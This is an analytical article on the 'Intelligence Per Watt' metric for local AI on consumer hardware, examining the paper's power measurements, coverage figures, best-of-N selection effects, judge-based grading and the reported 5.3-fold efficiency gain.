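# Intelligence per watt of local AI on consumer hardware

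## What intelligence per watt measures

Intelligence per watt (IPW) measures how efficiently an AI model runs on a given chip. It is the share of questions the model answers correctly, divided by the electrical power the chip draws while answering. Saad-Falcon, Narayan and colleagues at Stanford University and Together AI, a company that rents out computing for AI, proposed it in *Intelligence Per Watt* in November 2025 and revised the paper through August 2026. They wanted to know whether laptops, desktops and phones could take over some of the work of data centers, which take years to build and need a great deal of capital and grid power. They argue that the largest models are not needed for requests for practical guidance, information or help with writing, which make up 77% of ChatGPT requests.

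### The mainframe analogy

Saad-Falcon and colleagues take the move from mainframes to personal computers as their precedent. In the 1960s, many people shared time on one central mainframe. Work later moved to PCs, they say, because computing had become efficient enough for a small machine to do what its owner needed with the power it had, not because PCs outperformed mainframes. They cite the energy researcher Jonathan Koomey's finding that performance per watt doubled about every 1.5 years from 1946 to 2009.

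Koomey's own figures differ a little. *Assessing trends in the electrical efficiency of computation over time* (Koomey, 2010) gave a doubling time of 1.6 years for all computers over that period and 1.5 years for personal computers from 1975. Koomey calculated efficiency by dividing the computations a machine could do in an hour at full load by the electricity it used in that hour. Some of the power data came from old publications, and the rest came from metering surviving machines.

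The pace has since slowed. In *Our latest on energy efficiency of computing over time*, Koomey reported that energy efficiency doubled every 2.6 years after 2000. For the chips that run AI, the research group Epoch AI found in *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024) that efficiency doubled every two years.

IPW is only loosely analogous to Koomey's measure. Koomey counted computations per kilowatt-hour, a unit of energy, while IPW divides accuracy by power. Accuracy also has a ceiling, unlike a count of computations, so a system that already answers 70% of queries correctly can raise its IPW by at most a factor of 1.4 through better answers. Any further rise has to come from drawing less power.

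### Terms and formulas

Inference means running a trained model to answer a query. An accelerator, such as a graphics processor (GPU), does most of the arithmetic. A language model generates text in tokens, each a word or part of one. Its parameters are the numbers set during training. A dense model uses every parameter to produce each token. A mixture-of-experts model contains many sub-networks and uses only a few for each token, so only a fraction of its parameters are active.

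Saad-Falcon and colleagues call a model local if it has at most 20 billion active parameters. GPT-OSS-120B, an OpenAI model that anyone can download, qualifies even though it has about 120 billion parameters in total. Qwen3-32B, a dense model from Alibaba, exceeds the limit, but they still used it to compare chips.

A device has to hold all of a model's parameters in memory, whether or not they are active. At 16 bits per parameter, a model with 120 billion parameters takes up 240 gigabytes. Quantization stores the parameters at lower precision, usually 8 or 4 bits, but the model loses some accuracy. At 4 bits, the same model needs about 60 gigabytes and fits on a well-equipped desktop computer.

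Batch size is the number of queries a chip processes at once. Data centers use large batches, which spread the chip's power over many answers, while a device with one user usually has a batch of one. The study's main comparisons use a batch of one, including on data-center chips.

A watt is a unit of power, the rate at which a device draws energy. A joule is the energy that one watt delivers in one second, so a 10-watt lamp uses 600 joules a minute. The two main formulas are:

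IPW = mean accuracy ÷ mean power draw in watts

IPJ (intelligence per joule) = mean accuracy ÷ mean energy per query in joules

Wrong answers add nothing to the numerator, but the power used to produce them still counts. Saad-Falcon and colleagues describe accuracy as a percentage, but their published IPW values use a fraction, 0.425 rather than 42.5. They call accuracy an imperfect proxy for what a model can do. Two variants, perplexity per watt and perplexity per joule, replace accuracy with a measure of how badly a model predicts a given text. Lower perplexity is better, so the ratio must use its inverse for a higher score to mean a better system.

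### Models, queries and chips

The study covers more than 20 local models. Most belong to four families: Alibaba's Qwen3, OpenAI's GPT-OSS, Google's Gemma 3 and IBM's Granite 4.0. The authors tested them on about 1.04 million queries:

- 500,000 from WildChat, a collection of real ChatGPT conversations
- 500,000 from NaturalReasoning, a set of hard reasoning questions
- 12,000 from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of knowledge across many fields
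- 26,500 from SuperGPQA, a multiple-choice test at graduate level

Every query is single-turn, with one question and one answer. WildChat queries were limited to English, and NaturalReasoning queries to those with a reference answer. Duplicates, unintelligible prompts and anything over 32,000 characters were removed. Each response was graded by an AI judge or by comparison with a reference answer.

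The even split between the two big sources was a design choice, and it matters because their subjects differ so much. Arts, design and media account for 47% of the WildChat queries and 0.5% of the NaturalReasoning ones.

The authors speak of eight accelerators plus a phone, though their list of specifications has nine plus the phone:

| Chip | Where it runs | Memory | Memory bandwidth | Rated power |
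|---|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA Quadro RTX 6000 | Workstation | 24 GB | 672 GB/s | 295 W |
| NVIDIA RTX 6000 Ada | Workstation | 48 GB | 960 GB/s | 300 W |
| Apple M4 Max | Desktop (Mac Studio) | 128 GB | 546 GB/s | 480 W (whole computer's power supply) |
| Apple A18 Pro | Phone (iPhone 16 Pro) | 8 GB | 60 GB/s | about 12 W |
| NVIDIA A100 | Data center | 40 GB | 1,555 GB/s | 400 W |
| NVIDIA H200 | Data center | 141 GB | 4,800 GB/s | 700 W |
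| NVIDIA GH200 | Data center | 144 GB | 4,800 GB/s | 1,000 W |
| NVIDIA B200 | Data center | 192 GB | 8,000 GB/s | 1,000 W |
| AMD MI300X | Data center | 192 GB | 5,300 GB/s | 750 W |
| SambaNova SN40L | Data center | 64 GB | 1,600 GB/s | 500 W |

How fast a model answers one user depends largely on bandwidth, the speed at which a chip reads its memory, because the chip must read the active parameters again for each token. The two NVIDIA cards at the top are professional parts that most people don't have in a home PC.

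### How the authors read power

Saad-Falcon and colleagues measured the power draw of NVIDIA, Apple and AMD chips with the makers' own monitoring software, sampling it every 50 milliseconds. They ran each query ten times and averaged the results.

The readings cover only the accelerator. They leave out the rest of the computer, power supply losses, the power a device draws while it waits for the next query and, in a data center, cooling. Leaving out idle power is fair for a laptop that would be on anyway, but less so for a desktop left running all day to serve an AI assistant. Koomey similarly argued that computers in general run at peak output for a tiny fraction of the year, so their efficiency in idle and standby can matter more.

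Foundation Capital's *Maximizing intelligence per watt*, an interview with two of the paper's authors on the investor's site, describes the denominator more broadly, as the power needed to run the entire system, including the software as well as the chip. Software choices affect an accelerator's power reading, but that reading excludes the power used by other components. *Best Personal AI Hardware* (rothgar, 2026) tests home AI machines with a meter at the wall socket, which measures the whole machine's power draw.

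Saad-Falcon and colleagues write that software readings may be off by 10–15%, but the study of NVIDIA's power sensors they cite for this doesn't contain that figure. That study, *Part-time Power Measurements* (Yang, Adámek and Armour, 2023), compared NVIDIA's readings with an external meter and found most of them within about 5% when the load was steady. Energy estimates based on a single run of a workload were off by 39% on average, and careful repetition cut that error to about 5%.

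One reason is that the sensors on A100 and H100 chips measure power during only 25 of every 100 milliseconds. On most recent NVIDIA cards, the reading also updates only every 100 milliseconds, so sampling every 50 milliseconds adds little information.

The 39% figure is probably too pessimistic for IPW, because most of the queries run for seconds and ten repeats come fairly close to the practice that Yang and colleagues recommend. Repetition does not remove the 5% error, which comes from the components on each individual card, and Yang and colleagues warn against comparing different GPUs for that reason. An error of that size could not reverse a 40% gap between two chips, but it could make a 10% gap unclear.

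Comparisons between chip makers are even less reliable because their power readings cover different components. NVIDIA's software reports power for the whole board, including memory, whereas the authors describe Apple's figure as covering only the GPU part of the chip. On the GH200, which combines a GPU and a CPU, Yang and colleagues found that the "instant" power reading covers both.

The M4 Max numbers also look inconsistent. Dividing a model's accuracy by its IPW gives the power figure used in the calculation. The result is 352 or 353 watts for each of four Qwen3 models, from 4 to 32 billion parameters, but 171 watts for GPT-OSS-120B. The published figure for a 4-bit Qwen3-4B is 240 watts. Differences in how models load the chip could explain this spread, but then the four Qwen3 figures should not agree so closely, so the M4 Max's absolute scores warrant some caution.

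### Why watts and joules can disagree

The larger objection to IPW is that it doesn't account for how long an answer takes. Ordinary performance per watt divides calculations per second by joules per second, so the seconds cancel and leave calculations per joule. Accuracy is not a rate, so the seconds don't cancel in IPW. If an engineer slows a chip to half speed and its power falls by half, each answer takes twice as long and uses the same energy, but IPW doubles.

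If power is steady, energy is power multiplied by time, so IPJ equals IPW divided by the seconds per query. A device with a higher IPW than another will still have a lower IPJ if its speed disadvantage is proportionally larger than its IPW advantage.

The authors' measurements of Qwen3-4B, a model small enough for a phone, contain such a case:

| | iPhone 16 Pro, 16 bits | RTX 6000 Ada, 4 bits |
|---|---|---|
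| Accuracy | 42.5% | 44.5% |
| Power | 12 W | 220 W |
| Time per query | 92.5 s | 2.5 s |
| Energy per query | 1,110 J | 550 J |
| Accuracy per watt | 0.035 | 0.0020 |
| Accuracy per joule | 0.00038 | 0.00081 |

The phone is about 17 times better per watt, but it takes 37 times as long, so it is less than half as good per joule.

Numerical precision explains part of this reversal. At 4 bits, the phone answers in 36.8 seconds, uses 350 joules, gets 38.0% right and scores higher both per watt and per joule. The reversal also occurs on other hardware. On a set of multi-step terminal tasks with MiniMax-M2.5, the M4 Max scored 3.7 times higher per watt than a server with eight H100 chips, but the server scored three times higher per joule.

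The paper lists the phone's IPW at 16 bits as 0.0118, a third of the value implied by its accuracy and power. All five of the phone's IPW figures are low by about that factor, while the per-joule figures and the workstation rows are consistent. If this is an error, it understates the phone's lead over workstation chips. The paper reports a per-watt lead of roughly seven times at 4 bits, but its accuracies and wattages imply about twenty.

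IPW's proponents defend leaving out time on the grounds that watts suit devices limited by heat, while joules suit energy budgets. This is partly right, since a phone cannot shed 220 watts and a model that needs that much power is useless on one. But a heat limit is a reason to cap power, not to divide by it. Among the systems that fit under the cap, most users would want the quick one, yet IPW gives a 92-second answer as much credit as a 2-second answer at the same power. The slower answer also uses more joules, which drain the battery or add to the electricity bill.

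### Other measures of efficiency

The idea of scoring AI on efficiency as well as accuracy predates IPW. In "Green AI" (2020), Roy Schwartz and colleagues urged researchers to report both. MLPerf Power, an industry benchmark, set common rules for measuring the power of machine-learning systems of all sizes. Seven months before IPW, "Watts-Per-Intelligence" (2025) used the inverse ratio in a theoretical analysis that starts from the minimum energy physics requires for computation.

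Several later studies divide by energy. *The SIMPLE Law for Energy Cost of LLM Inference* (2026) uses intelligence per joule, and *More Accurate or More Efficient?* (2026) counts correct answers per watt-hour. *Token Arena* (2026) reports joules per correct answer and adds an allowance for the data center's overhead. Researchers at the chip company Graphcore, in their own *Intelligence per Watt*, called the metric timely but objected that a batch size of one looks nothing like a large inference system.

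Accuracy per unit of energy can favor a system that uses little energy but is usually wrong. *The SIMPLE Law for Energy Cost of LLM Inference* reports results for a small Qwen3 model on competition mathematics with increasing allowances for reasoning. Between about 4,000 and about 9,500 tokens, the share of problems it solved rose from 14% to 38%, but its score fell from 46.8 to 25.8 percentage points per kilojoule. In the phone results, the model with the best accuracy per joule, a small IBM Granite, is also the least accurate of the group, at 28.5%.

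## What share of queries local models can answer

Saad-Falcon and colleagues give two figures for coverage, the share of queries a local model answers acceptably. The best single local model they tested, GPT-OSS-120B, covers 71.3%. Coverage rises to 88.7% if a query counts when at least one of the 20 or more local models answers it acceptably. They call this looser measure best-of-local and give it first in their abstract and conclusion.

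Neither the 71.4% nor the 88.7% figure is quite a share of queries. The 71.4% is the plain average of GPT-OSS-120B's scores on four datasets: 88.9% on WildChat, 64.9% on NaturalReasoning, 80.4% on MMLU-Pro and 51.5% on SuperGPQA. A set of 12,000 multiple-choice questions therefore counts as much as a set of half a million chats. Weighting each score by its number of queries gives about 76%. The 88.7% is also close to a plain average of four scores.

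GPT-OSS-120B is too large for most laptops, even when quantized to 4 bits. The models that fit on smaller machines do worse, especially on chat. GPT-OSS-20B averaged 66.7% over the four tests and scored 77.3% on chat, while Qwen3-8B averaged 58.3% and scored 50.2% on chat.

### How the authors graded answers

On the two multiple-choice tests, an answer is correct if the chosen option matches the reference. For NaturalReasoning, Saad-Falcon and colleagues had a language model judge whether each response was correct and complete by comparing it with a reference answer.

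Most WildChat requests have no single right answer, so a judge model compares the local model's reply with one from a reference model. The judge first writes its own answer, then classifies the prompt as technical or open-ended. It rates replies to technical prompts only on correctness, and replies to open-ended prompts also on qualities such as helpfulness and creativity. It gives one of five verdicts, from a clear win for one reply, through a tie, to a clear win for the other. A tie counts as a success for the local model, so a chat score of 88.9% means that the judge rarely rated the reference reply better. The local model could also get credit for a wrong answer if the reference reply contains the same mistake.

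It isn't entirely clear which model wrote the reference replies. The paper names Qwen3-235B, a large open model from Alibaba, but Saad-Falcon and colleagues name GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro in their blog post. The paper's account is more likely to match the published scores, because its WildChat results include GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro among the models tested and omit Qwen3-235B as the reference. If so, the standard was lower than "frontier model" suggests, since Qwen3-235B scored below the best closed model on all three of the other tests, by 13 points on NaturalReasoning.

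The paper also names two different judges. It names GPT-4o in its description of the grading and Qwen3-235B in its list of limitations. If Qwen3-235B was the judge, it compared other models' replies with its own.

One result suggests that the chat test can't rank strong models. GPT-5 scored 81.9% on it, below GPT-OSS-120B's 89.2% in the same comparison, although GPT-5 was 18 points ahead on NaturalReasoning and 8 to 9 points ahead on the multiple-choice tests. Perhaps the judge preferred GPT-OSS-120B's style, or most of the prompts were so easy that either model's reply was good enough. The second explanation would support the case for local models, but the scores alone don't show which explanation is right. The share of chats that local models can handle is also uncertain. In a separate chart of progress over time, the best local model won or tied only 78.2% of chats against Qwen3-235B in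 August 2025.

### Picking the best of many

The gap between 71.3% and 88.7% comes from giving each query more than 20 chances. Saad-Falcon and colleagues attribute it to the models' complementary strengths, which a good router could exploit by sending each query to the right model. But some of the gap must be luck. MMLU-Pro questions have ten options, so a model that guesses at random gets 10% of them right. If 20 models guess independently, the chance that at least one gets a given question right is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88%.

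Real models learn from similar data and often make the same mistakes, so lucky guesses add less than they would if the models guessed independently. They could still account for much of the gain. GPT-OSS-120B misses 19.6% of the MMLU-Pro questions, and for about 61% of those, at least one other local model is right. With nineteen independent guessers, at least one would be right on 86%. We therefore can't tell from the scores how much of the improvement is skill.

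Open-ended questions are harder to answer correctly by luck, but the judge can grade them wrongly. If the judge wrongly accepted 5% of bad answers and its errors were independent, at least one of 20 bad answers to the same question would pass 64% of the time. Running GPT-OSS-120B 20 times on every query, and counting the query as answered if any run succeeds, would help separate the effect of repeated attempts from the effect of differences between models.

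A user can't get correct answers to 88.7% of queries without knowing which of 20 answers to trust. That would take an oracle router, an idealized program that identifies in advance which models will answer correctly.

The comparison with cloud models has a related problem:

| Test | GPT-OSS-120B | Any of 20+ local models | Best single cloud model |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildChat | 88.9% | about 98% | 89.5% |
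| NaturalReasoning | 64.9% | 88.3% | 82.9% |
| MMLU-Pro | 80.4% | 92.4% | 87.4% |
| SuperGPQA | 51.5% | 77.0% | 66.5% |

Saad-Falcon and colleagues write in their blog post that choosing the best local model for each query beats choosing the best cloud model on three of the four tests. But their "best-of-cloud" scores for NaturalReasoning, MMLU-Pro and SuperGPQA are identical to those of the best single cloud model, which is GPT-5 on the first and Gemini 2.5 Pro on the other two. Choosing the best of the three cloud models for each query would almost certainly have raised the scores. The published comparison gives the local side more than 20 attempts at each question and the cloud side one. With one model on each side, the cloud model scores higher on all four tests, though by less than a point on chat.

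Saad-Falcon and colleagues attribute the local models' lead on reasoning to a "best-of-N selection effect", with 20 or more local models compared against three cloud models. The imbalance is even larger if each cloud score comes from a single model.

The best-of-local figures are also inconsistent. A breakdown by occupation gives the share of queries that at least one local model solved as 98.4% for WildChat and 63.0% for NaturalReasoning. The paper's routing simulation uses the average of the two, 80.7%. The NaturalReasoning figure is 25 points below the 88.3% in the table above, and it can't be right for the full set of models, because GPT-OSS-120B, one of those models, scored 64.9% by itself. The breakdown may come from an earlier or smaller set of models. For the multiple-choice tests, the paper's text gives 93.4% and 83.6%, but its chart gives 92.4% and 77.0%.

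The 71.3% is the sounder of the two headline figures. It describes something a person could install, and it doesn't depend on hindsight.

### Where local models fail

The clearest divide in scores is between chat and reasoning queries. GPT-OSS-120B scores 24 points lower on NaturalReasoning than on WildChat, and another 13 points lower on SuperGPQA's graduate-level questions.

Saad-Falcon and colleagues also report a divide by subject. Best-of-local coverage is above 90% in creative fields but only 60% or 68% in architecture and engineering, depending on which passage of the paper one reads. Much of this comes from the mix of sources. Nearly all the arts and media queries are WildChat conversations, whereas five in six of the engineering queries come from NaturalReasoning. Within a single source, the pattern changes:

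| Subject | Solved by at least one local model, WildChat | Solved by at least one local model, NaturalReasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Computing and mathematics | 99.5% | 67.3% |
| Arts, design and media | 98.7% | 52.9% |
| Life, physical and social science | 98.8% | 60.5% |
| Business and finance | 97.8% | 55.3% |
| Architecture and engineering | 98.9% | 40.8% |

These figures come from the breakdown with the suspiciously low total, so the differences between rows are more useful than the figures themselves. Engineering is the weakest large subject on NaturalReasoning, but arts comes next. Arts and media is also GPT-OSS-120B's worst subject on WildChat, at 84.8%, and the model's 51.6% for engineering on SuperGPQA matches its overall score there. The kind of question seems to matter more than the field it belongs to. A local model serves an engineer well for tidying up a report, but not for a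 hard calculation.

One study sorted questions into five levels of difficulty, based on the smallest model that could solve them in August 2025. Models with up to 4, 8 and 20 billion parameters could solve questions at levels 1, 2 and 3, respectively. Level 4 questions needed a larger model, and no model solved those at level 5. Between 2023 and 2025, local models' scores on reasoning questions rose by 24 to 54 percentage points on the first three levels, from 7.9% to 31.7% on level 4, and only from 3.3% to 4.7% on level 5.

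The level 5 result is partly circular, since questions were assigned to that level because models failed them. It also rests on only 134 problems, 16.5% of the reasoning set used for this analysis, which implies a set of about 800 problems rather than the full 500,000. A chart caption in the paper gives 51% for level 5, which doesn't match the text. The analysis does show that no model tested could solve about a sixth of those reasoning problems, so sending them to the larger models in the study would not have helped.

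### Agent tasks

An AI agent works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a web browser or a command line. Saad-Falcon and colleagues left agent tasks out of the original study and noted that local models trail frontier models by up to 45 points on tool use, long-range planning and long documents. The revised paper adds two small tests, one with 165 general-assistant tasks from the GAIA benchmark and one with 80 command-line tasks from TerminalBench 2.

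| Test and model | Apple M4 Max | Server with eight H100 chips |
|---|---|---|
| GAIA, MiniMax-M2.5 | 14.2% | 16.4% |
| GAIA, Qwen3-30B | 6.4% | 8.6% |
| TerminalBench 2, MiniMax-M2.5 | 37.5% | 39.7% |
| TerminalBench 2, GPT-OSS-120B | 28.2% | 30.4% |

GPT-OSS-120B, which covers 71% of single questions, completed 28% of the command-line tasks on a Mac. Absolute scores like these matter more here than the gap between the Mac and the server, which Saad-Falcon and colleagues emphasize is only about 2.2 points. Both machines ran the same open models, with compressed copies on the Mac, so the gap measures how much compression lowers scores. It doesn't measure how far local models trail GPT-5 or other closed models, because the study tested none. With 80 tasks, the margin of error is also about twice the gap.

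How much this limits the case for local AI depends on how much AI use is agentic. "Intelligence per Watt" describes that share as substantial and growing but gives no figure. Counting user requests would probably understate it, since one agent task can involve dozens of calls to a model. Without a figure for agentic use, the 71.3% can't be converted into a share of all AI use.

### Local models in late 2026

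The study's models date from 2025, and newer local and frontier models have come out since. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that a single high-end gaming card, NVIDIA's RTX 5090, could run models that matched the best available 6 to 12 months earlier. For example, a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model released in July 2025 scored 53 on an index of general ability, and OpenAI's o1 had scored 52 the previous December. Epoch AI warned that the practical lag may be longer, because developers of small models are more likely to tune them for particular benchmarks.

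More recent estimates mostly cover open-weight models of any size, which anyone can download. Epoch AI estimated that these models lagged closed models by an average of four months between January and May 2026. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) found a similar lag of 4.4 months in the length of task a model can complete, a measure more directly relevant to agents.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how far open models lag behind closed ones by finding when a closed model first reached the same score. On December 3, the leading open model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the leading American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. These lags are a poor guide to what home computers can run, though. Ergo has 1.1 trillion parameters and would take up about 550 gigabytes at 4 bits, more than four times the memory of a 128-gigabyte laptop.

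Models that fit on a laptop have improved quickly. *Two Years of Local AI on a Laptop* (2026) tracked the best open model that could run on a 128-gigabyte MacBook Pro. The top score on an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis rose from 10 in May 2024 to 47 in May 2026. The 2026 model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, fits only when compressed to roughly 2 bits per parameter, and the compressed copy may not perform as well as the original. When Saad-Falcon and colleagues compressed eight models from 16 bits to 8 and then to 4, accuracy fell by about 2.5 points at each step, but they did not test compression below 4 bits.

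Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B, released in August 2026, needs much less compression. It runs on home graphics cards once quantized, according to the Chinese news report *刚刚，阿里Qwen3.8-27B开源！家用显卡可跑，能看图看视频* (智东西, 2026). In Alibaba's tests, it beat Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released earlier that year, on some coding and computer-use benchmarks. That would put the lag on those tasks at under eight months, within or below Epoch AI's older range. Qwen3.8-27B is a dense model, and its 27 billion parameters put it over the study's limit for local models, even though it needs far less memory than GPT-OSS-120B.

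Qwen3.8 27B is accurate, but its answers are very long. Artificial Analysis' *Qwen3.8 27B* ranks it first among 135 open models of similar size, with a score of 52 against a median of 9, but the model generated 160 million tokens during the tests, compared with a median of 43 million. Willison (2026), in *Qwen 3.8 27B is excellent, but it defaults to wildly overthinking things*, ran a 17-gigabyte version at home and asked it to draw a pelican on a bicycle. At the default setting, this took 21 minutes, and the model used 22,276 tokens for reasoning and 3,223 for the output. The model also has medium and low reasoning settings, which make it reason less and answer faster.

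## The reported 5.3-fold improvement and its two parts

Saad-Falcon and colleagues report that IPW improved 5.3-fold between 2023 and 2025, with a factor of 3.1 from better models and 1.7 from better hardware. They calculated the gain from three pairs, each combining the best local model of its year with what they considered the state-of-the-art local chip:

| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
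| Model | Mixtral-8x7B | Llama-3.1-8B | GPT-OSS-120B |
| Chip | NVIDIA Quadro RTX 6000 | NVIDIA RTX 6000 Ada | Apple M4 Max |
| Accuracy | 23.2% | 48.7% | 71.3% |
| IPW | 0.000792 | 0.00180 | 0.00418 |
| Implied power | 293 W | 271 W | 171 W |

Mixtral is a mixture-of-experts model from the French company Mistral, with 47 billion parameters, about 13 billion of them active. Llama-3.1-8B is a dense model from Meta. The last row of the table, which is not in the paper, is each accuracy divided by its IPW.

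### Where the 3.1 and the 1.7 come from

Since IPW is accuracy divided by power, any change in it splits exactly into a change in accuracy and a change in power:

(71.3 ÷ 23.2) × (293 ÷ 171) = 3.07 × 1.72 = 5.3

That is a gain of 2.3 times a year, or a doubling about every ten months.

Accuracy and power use did not improve evenly. From 2023 to 2024, accuracy doubled while power fell by only 8%. From 2024 to 2025, accuracy rose by a factor of 1.5 and power fell by 37%. Nearly all of the hardware gain therefore comes from the second period, when the hardware switched from an NVIDIA workstation card to an Apple desktop chip. The power readings before and after that switch are not directly comparable, because the two makers' software covers different components.

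Saad-Falcon and colleagues explained the split differently in the first version of the paper. They measured the model gain on a fixed chip, NVIDIA's H100, and the hardware gain by moving from the H100 to the newer Blackwell generation. In later versions they refer to the three pairs instead, as they already had in their November 2025 blog post. The first method is the better experiment because it changes one that a time, but it uses data-center chips. The second uses local chips but changes the model and the chip together. The three pairs reproduce the published 3.1 and 1.7 exactly, so those figures probably come from them.

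### Why the 1.7 is not purely a hardware gain

Accuracy depends almost entirely on the model, so it's reasonable to attribute the 3.1-fold gain to models. Power depends on both the model and the chip. A model that keeps a chip's arithmetic units busy draws more power than one that leaves them waiting for data from memory. The software that runs the model also matters. On the M4 Max, switching between three common inference programs changed IPW by 3–12%.

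The total gain depends heavily on which model is run on the M4 Max. Qwen3-32B scored 69.5% on that chip, almost as high as GPT-OSS-120B, but its IPW was only 0.00197. If the series ended with Qwen3-32B, the total gain would be 2.5-fold instead of 5.3-fold. The accuracy factor would hardly change, at 3.0, but the "hardware" factor would be 0.83, a loss, even though the chip is the same. Qwen3-32B is over the study's size limit for local models, but Qwen3-14B is within it and would give a total gain of 2.1-fold.

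Isolating the hardware gain requires running the same model on both chips. The authors did this for the 2024 and 2025 chips when they tested Qwen3-4B at 4 bits as a reference for their phone results:

| | RTX 6000 Ada (2024) | M4 Max (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 44.5% | 44.5% |
| Power | 220 W | 240 W |
| Time per query | 2.5 s | 3.5 s |
| Accuracy per watt | 0.00202 | 0.00185 |
| Accuracy per joule | 0.00081 | 0.00053 |

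Here the newer chip is 8% worse per watt and 34% worse per joule. One small model isn't conclusive evidence, but this comparison doesn't show the 37% fall in power seen in the main series between the same two chips.

The split also credits models with some of the improvement that came from hardware, because GPT-OSS-120B fits in the M4 Max's 128 gigabytes of memory but not in the Quadro's 24. This effect is small, though. GPT-OSS-20B, which fits in 24 gigabytes at 4 bits, averaged 66.7% on the study's four tests, which would still give a model factor of 2.9.

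### Checking the M4 Max's power draw

The paper's power figures for the M4 Max vary by a factor of two, from the 171 watts implied for GPT-OSS-120B to the roughly 352 watts implied for four Qwen3 models. The paper also lists 268 watts for GPT-OSS-120B on command-line tasks, and other agent tests drew between 245 and 305 watts.

It is odd that the Qwen3 figures agree so closely, since the M4 Max's IPW varied by 12–27% between repeated runs, depending on the model. The figures for the same four models also imply almost identical power draws on NVIDIA's B200, about 253 watts each. The authors may have used one power figure per chip for all four models.

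All the M4 Max figures are higher than the maximum Apple measured. Apple's *Mac Studio power consumption and thermal output (BTU) information* lists 145 watts for an M4 Max machine under maximum processor load. Apple measured this at the wall, so it covers the whole computer, including losses in its power supply. The 480 watts in the paper's list of chips is the "maximum continuous power" in Apple's *Mac Studio* specifications, which also cover models with the larger M3 Ultra chip. Even the M3 Ultra machine reached only 270 watts in Apple's test.

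Apple tested a version with 32 GPU cores and 36 gigabytes of memory, but the 128-gigabyte version has 40 GPU cores. If the whole computer's power rose in proportion to the number of GPU cores, the 128-gigabyte version would draw at most about 181 watts. A GPU reading of 352 watts is therefore not believable.

A developer's measurements on a Mac Studio suggest that 171 watts is also too high for the GPU alone. In *Powermetrics GPU power vs system DC power discrepancy on M4 Max*, a post on Apple's developer forum, a heavy GPU workload raised total system power by 179 watts, but the GPU figure in powermetrics, the Apple tool that Saad-Falcon and colleagues used, rose by only 65 watts. The developer found that the gap grew with the amount of data moving around the chip. On the newer M5 Max, Creative Strategies' *M5 Max* reports GPU power peaking briefly at around 80 watts. The 171 watts in the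 main series therefore looks more like the draw of a whole Mac Studio than a GPU reading.

The same tool, powermetrics, can also give readings that are far too low. *GreenBench (2026)* used it to measure an M4 Pro, a smaller chip, and got 0.47 watts for the CPU and GPU together while the chip ran language models. In The Eclectic Light Company's *M4 Pro full on* (2025), the CPU and GPU drew more than 50 watts at full load. Apple warns in the tool's help text that its values are estimates and should not be used to compare devices.

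The size of the reported gain depends heavily on which figure is right. With the accuracies and the Quadro's 293 watts unchanged, the alternatives give:

| M4 Max power | Origin of the figure | Gain in IPW, 2023–2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 65 W | Developer's GPU reading, rise under load | 14 |
| 145 W | Apple's maximum for the whole computer, 32-core GPU | 6.2 |
| 171 W | Implied by the main series | 5.3 |
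| 179 W | Developer's whole-system reading, rise under load | 5.0 |
| 268 W | Paper's figure for GPT-OSS-120B on command-line tasks | 3.4 |
| 352 W | Implied by the Qwen3 results | 2.6 |

The last two rows are physically implausible. NVIDIA's power reading for the Quadro includes memory, so the matching figure for the M4 Max should cover more than the GPU but less than the whole computer. That would put it between 65 and 179 watts and make the gain at least fivefold.

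However, the Quadro's figure may also be too high. It is almost equal to the card's rated maximum of 295 watts, which is a lot for a chip answering one query at a time. The B200 drew 255 watts doing the same, about a quarter of its rated power. The comparison isn't exact, because a big data-center chip has more capacity to leave idle. But if the Quadro really drew 200 watts, the 5.3-fold gain would shrink to 3.6-fold.

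### The choice of starting and end points

The paper lists the 2023 model as "Mixtral-8x7B-v0.1" and the 2024 model as "Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct". Mistral released two versions of Mixtral, and this name belongs to the base model, which Mistral had not tuned to follow instructions. A base model continues a text instead of answering a request, so it does badly in a chat test regardless of what it knows. The paper may use the name loosely for the tuned version. If the base model was tested, part of the 3.1 model factor reflects the difference between an untuned and a tuned model, and the tuned version of Mixtral already existed in 2023. If the 2023 model had scored ten points higher, the model factor would be 2.1 and the total gain 3.7.

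The 2024 score is also questionable, because the authors give the same figure, 48.7%, as the best local model's score on NaturalReasoning alone in April 2024, three months before Llama 3.1 came out. One of the two uses is probably a mistake, but it doesn't affect the 5.3-fold improvement, which depends only on the first and last years.

The Quadro RTX 6000 was an old card by 2023. The paper's reference list dates the card's data sheet to March 2019, and NVIDIA began selling the RTX 6000 Ada, the chip chosen for 2024, at the end of 2022. The older card's use has only a small effect on the total gain, because the two cards have similar implied power. Using the Ada's 271 watts as the starting point would reduce the gain from 5.3 to 4.9.

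Starting with a Mac would make a bigger difference. Apple's 2023 Mac Studio with an M2 Max chip has a listed maximum power of 145 watts, the same as the M4 Max machine. If those maximums are a fair guide to the power needed for inference, the hardware factor between the two Macs is about 1, and the whole improvement is the 3.1-fold gain from models. The earlier M1 Max machine had a maximum of 115 watts. Apple's newer chips do more work at similar or higher power, but IPW does not count the extra speed.

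The end point is also a choice. In their blog post, Saad-Falcon and colleagues call each pair optimal for its time, but the M4 Max with GPT-OSS-120B did not have the highest IPW in their results. An iPhone 16 Pro running Qwen3-4B at 4 bits scored 0.0133, even though the paper seems to understate the phone's figures. Using that pair as the end point would make the gain 17-fold, with a model that answers 38% of the questions in a smaller test set. The authors evidently put accuracy first when they picked each year's model, which is sensible, but it means the 5.3-fold gain doesn't track the best IPW available each year.

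### The 18-fold gain per joule

Saad-Falcon and colleagues report a much larger gain in intelligence per joule, 18-fold from April 2024 to August 2025. They attribute a factor of about 3.1 to models and 5.9 to hardware. They say the hardware factor is larger than it is for intelligence per watt because newer chips answer faster as well as drawing less power. A chip that draws 1.7 times less power and finishes 3.5 times faster uses about 6 times less energy.

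This reasoning is sound, but it doesn't hold for the chips in the per-watt series. The M4 Max has less memory bandwidth than the Quadro or the RTX 6000 Ada, so it would probably run the same model more slowly than either. If speed were exactly proportional to bandwidth, the hardware factor from the Quadro to the M4 Max would be 1.4 per joule, compared with 1.7 per watt.

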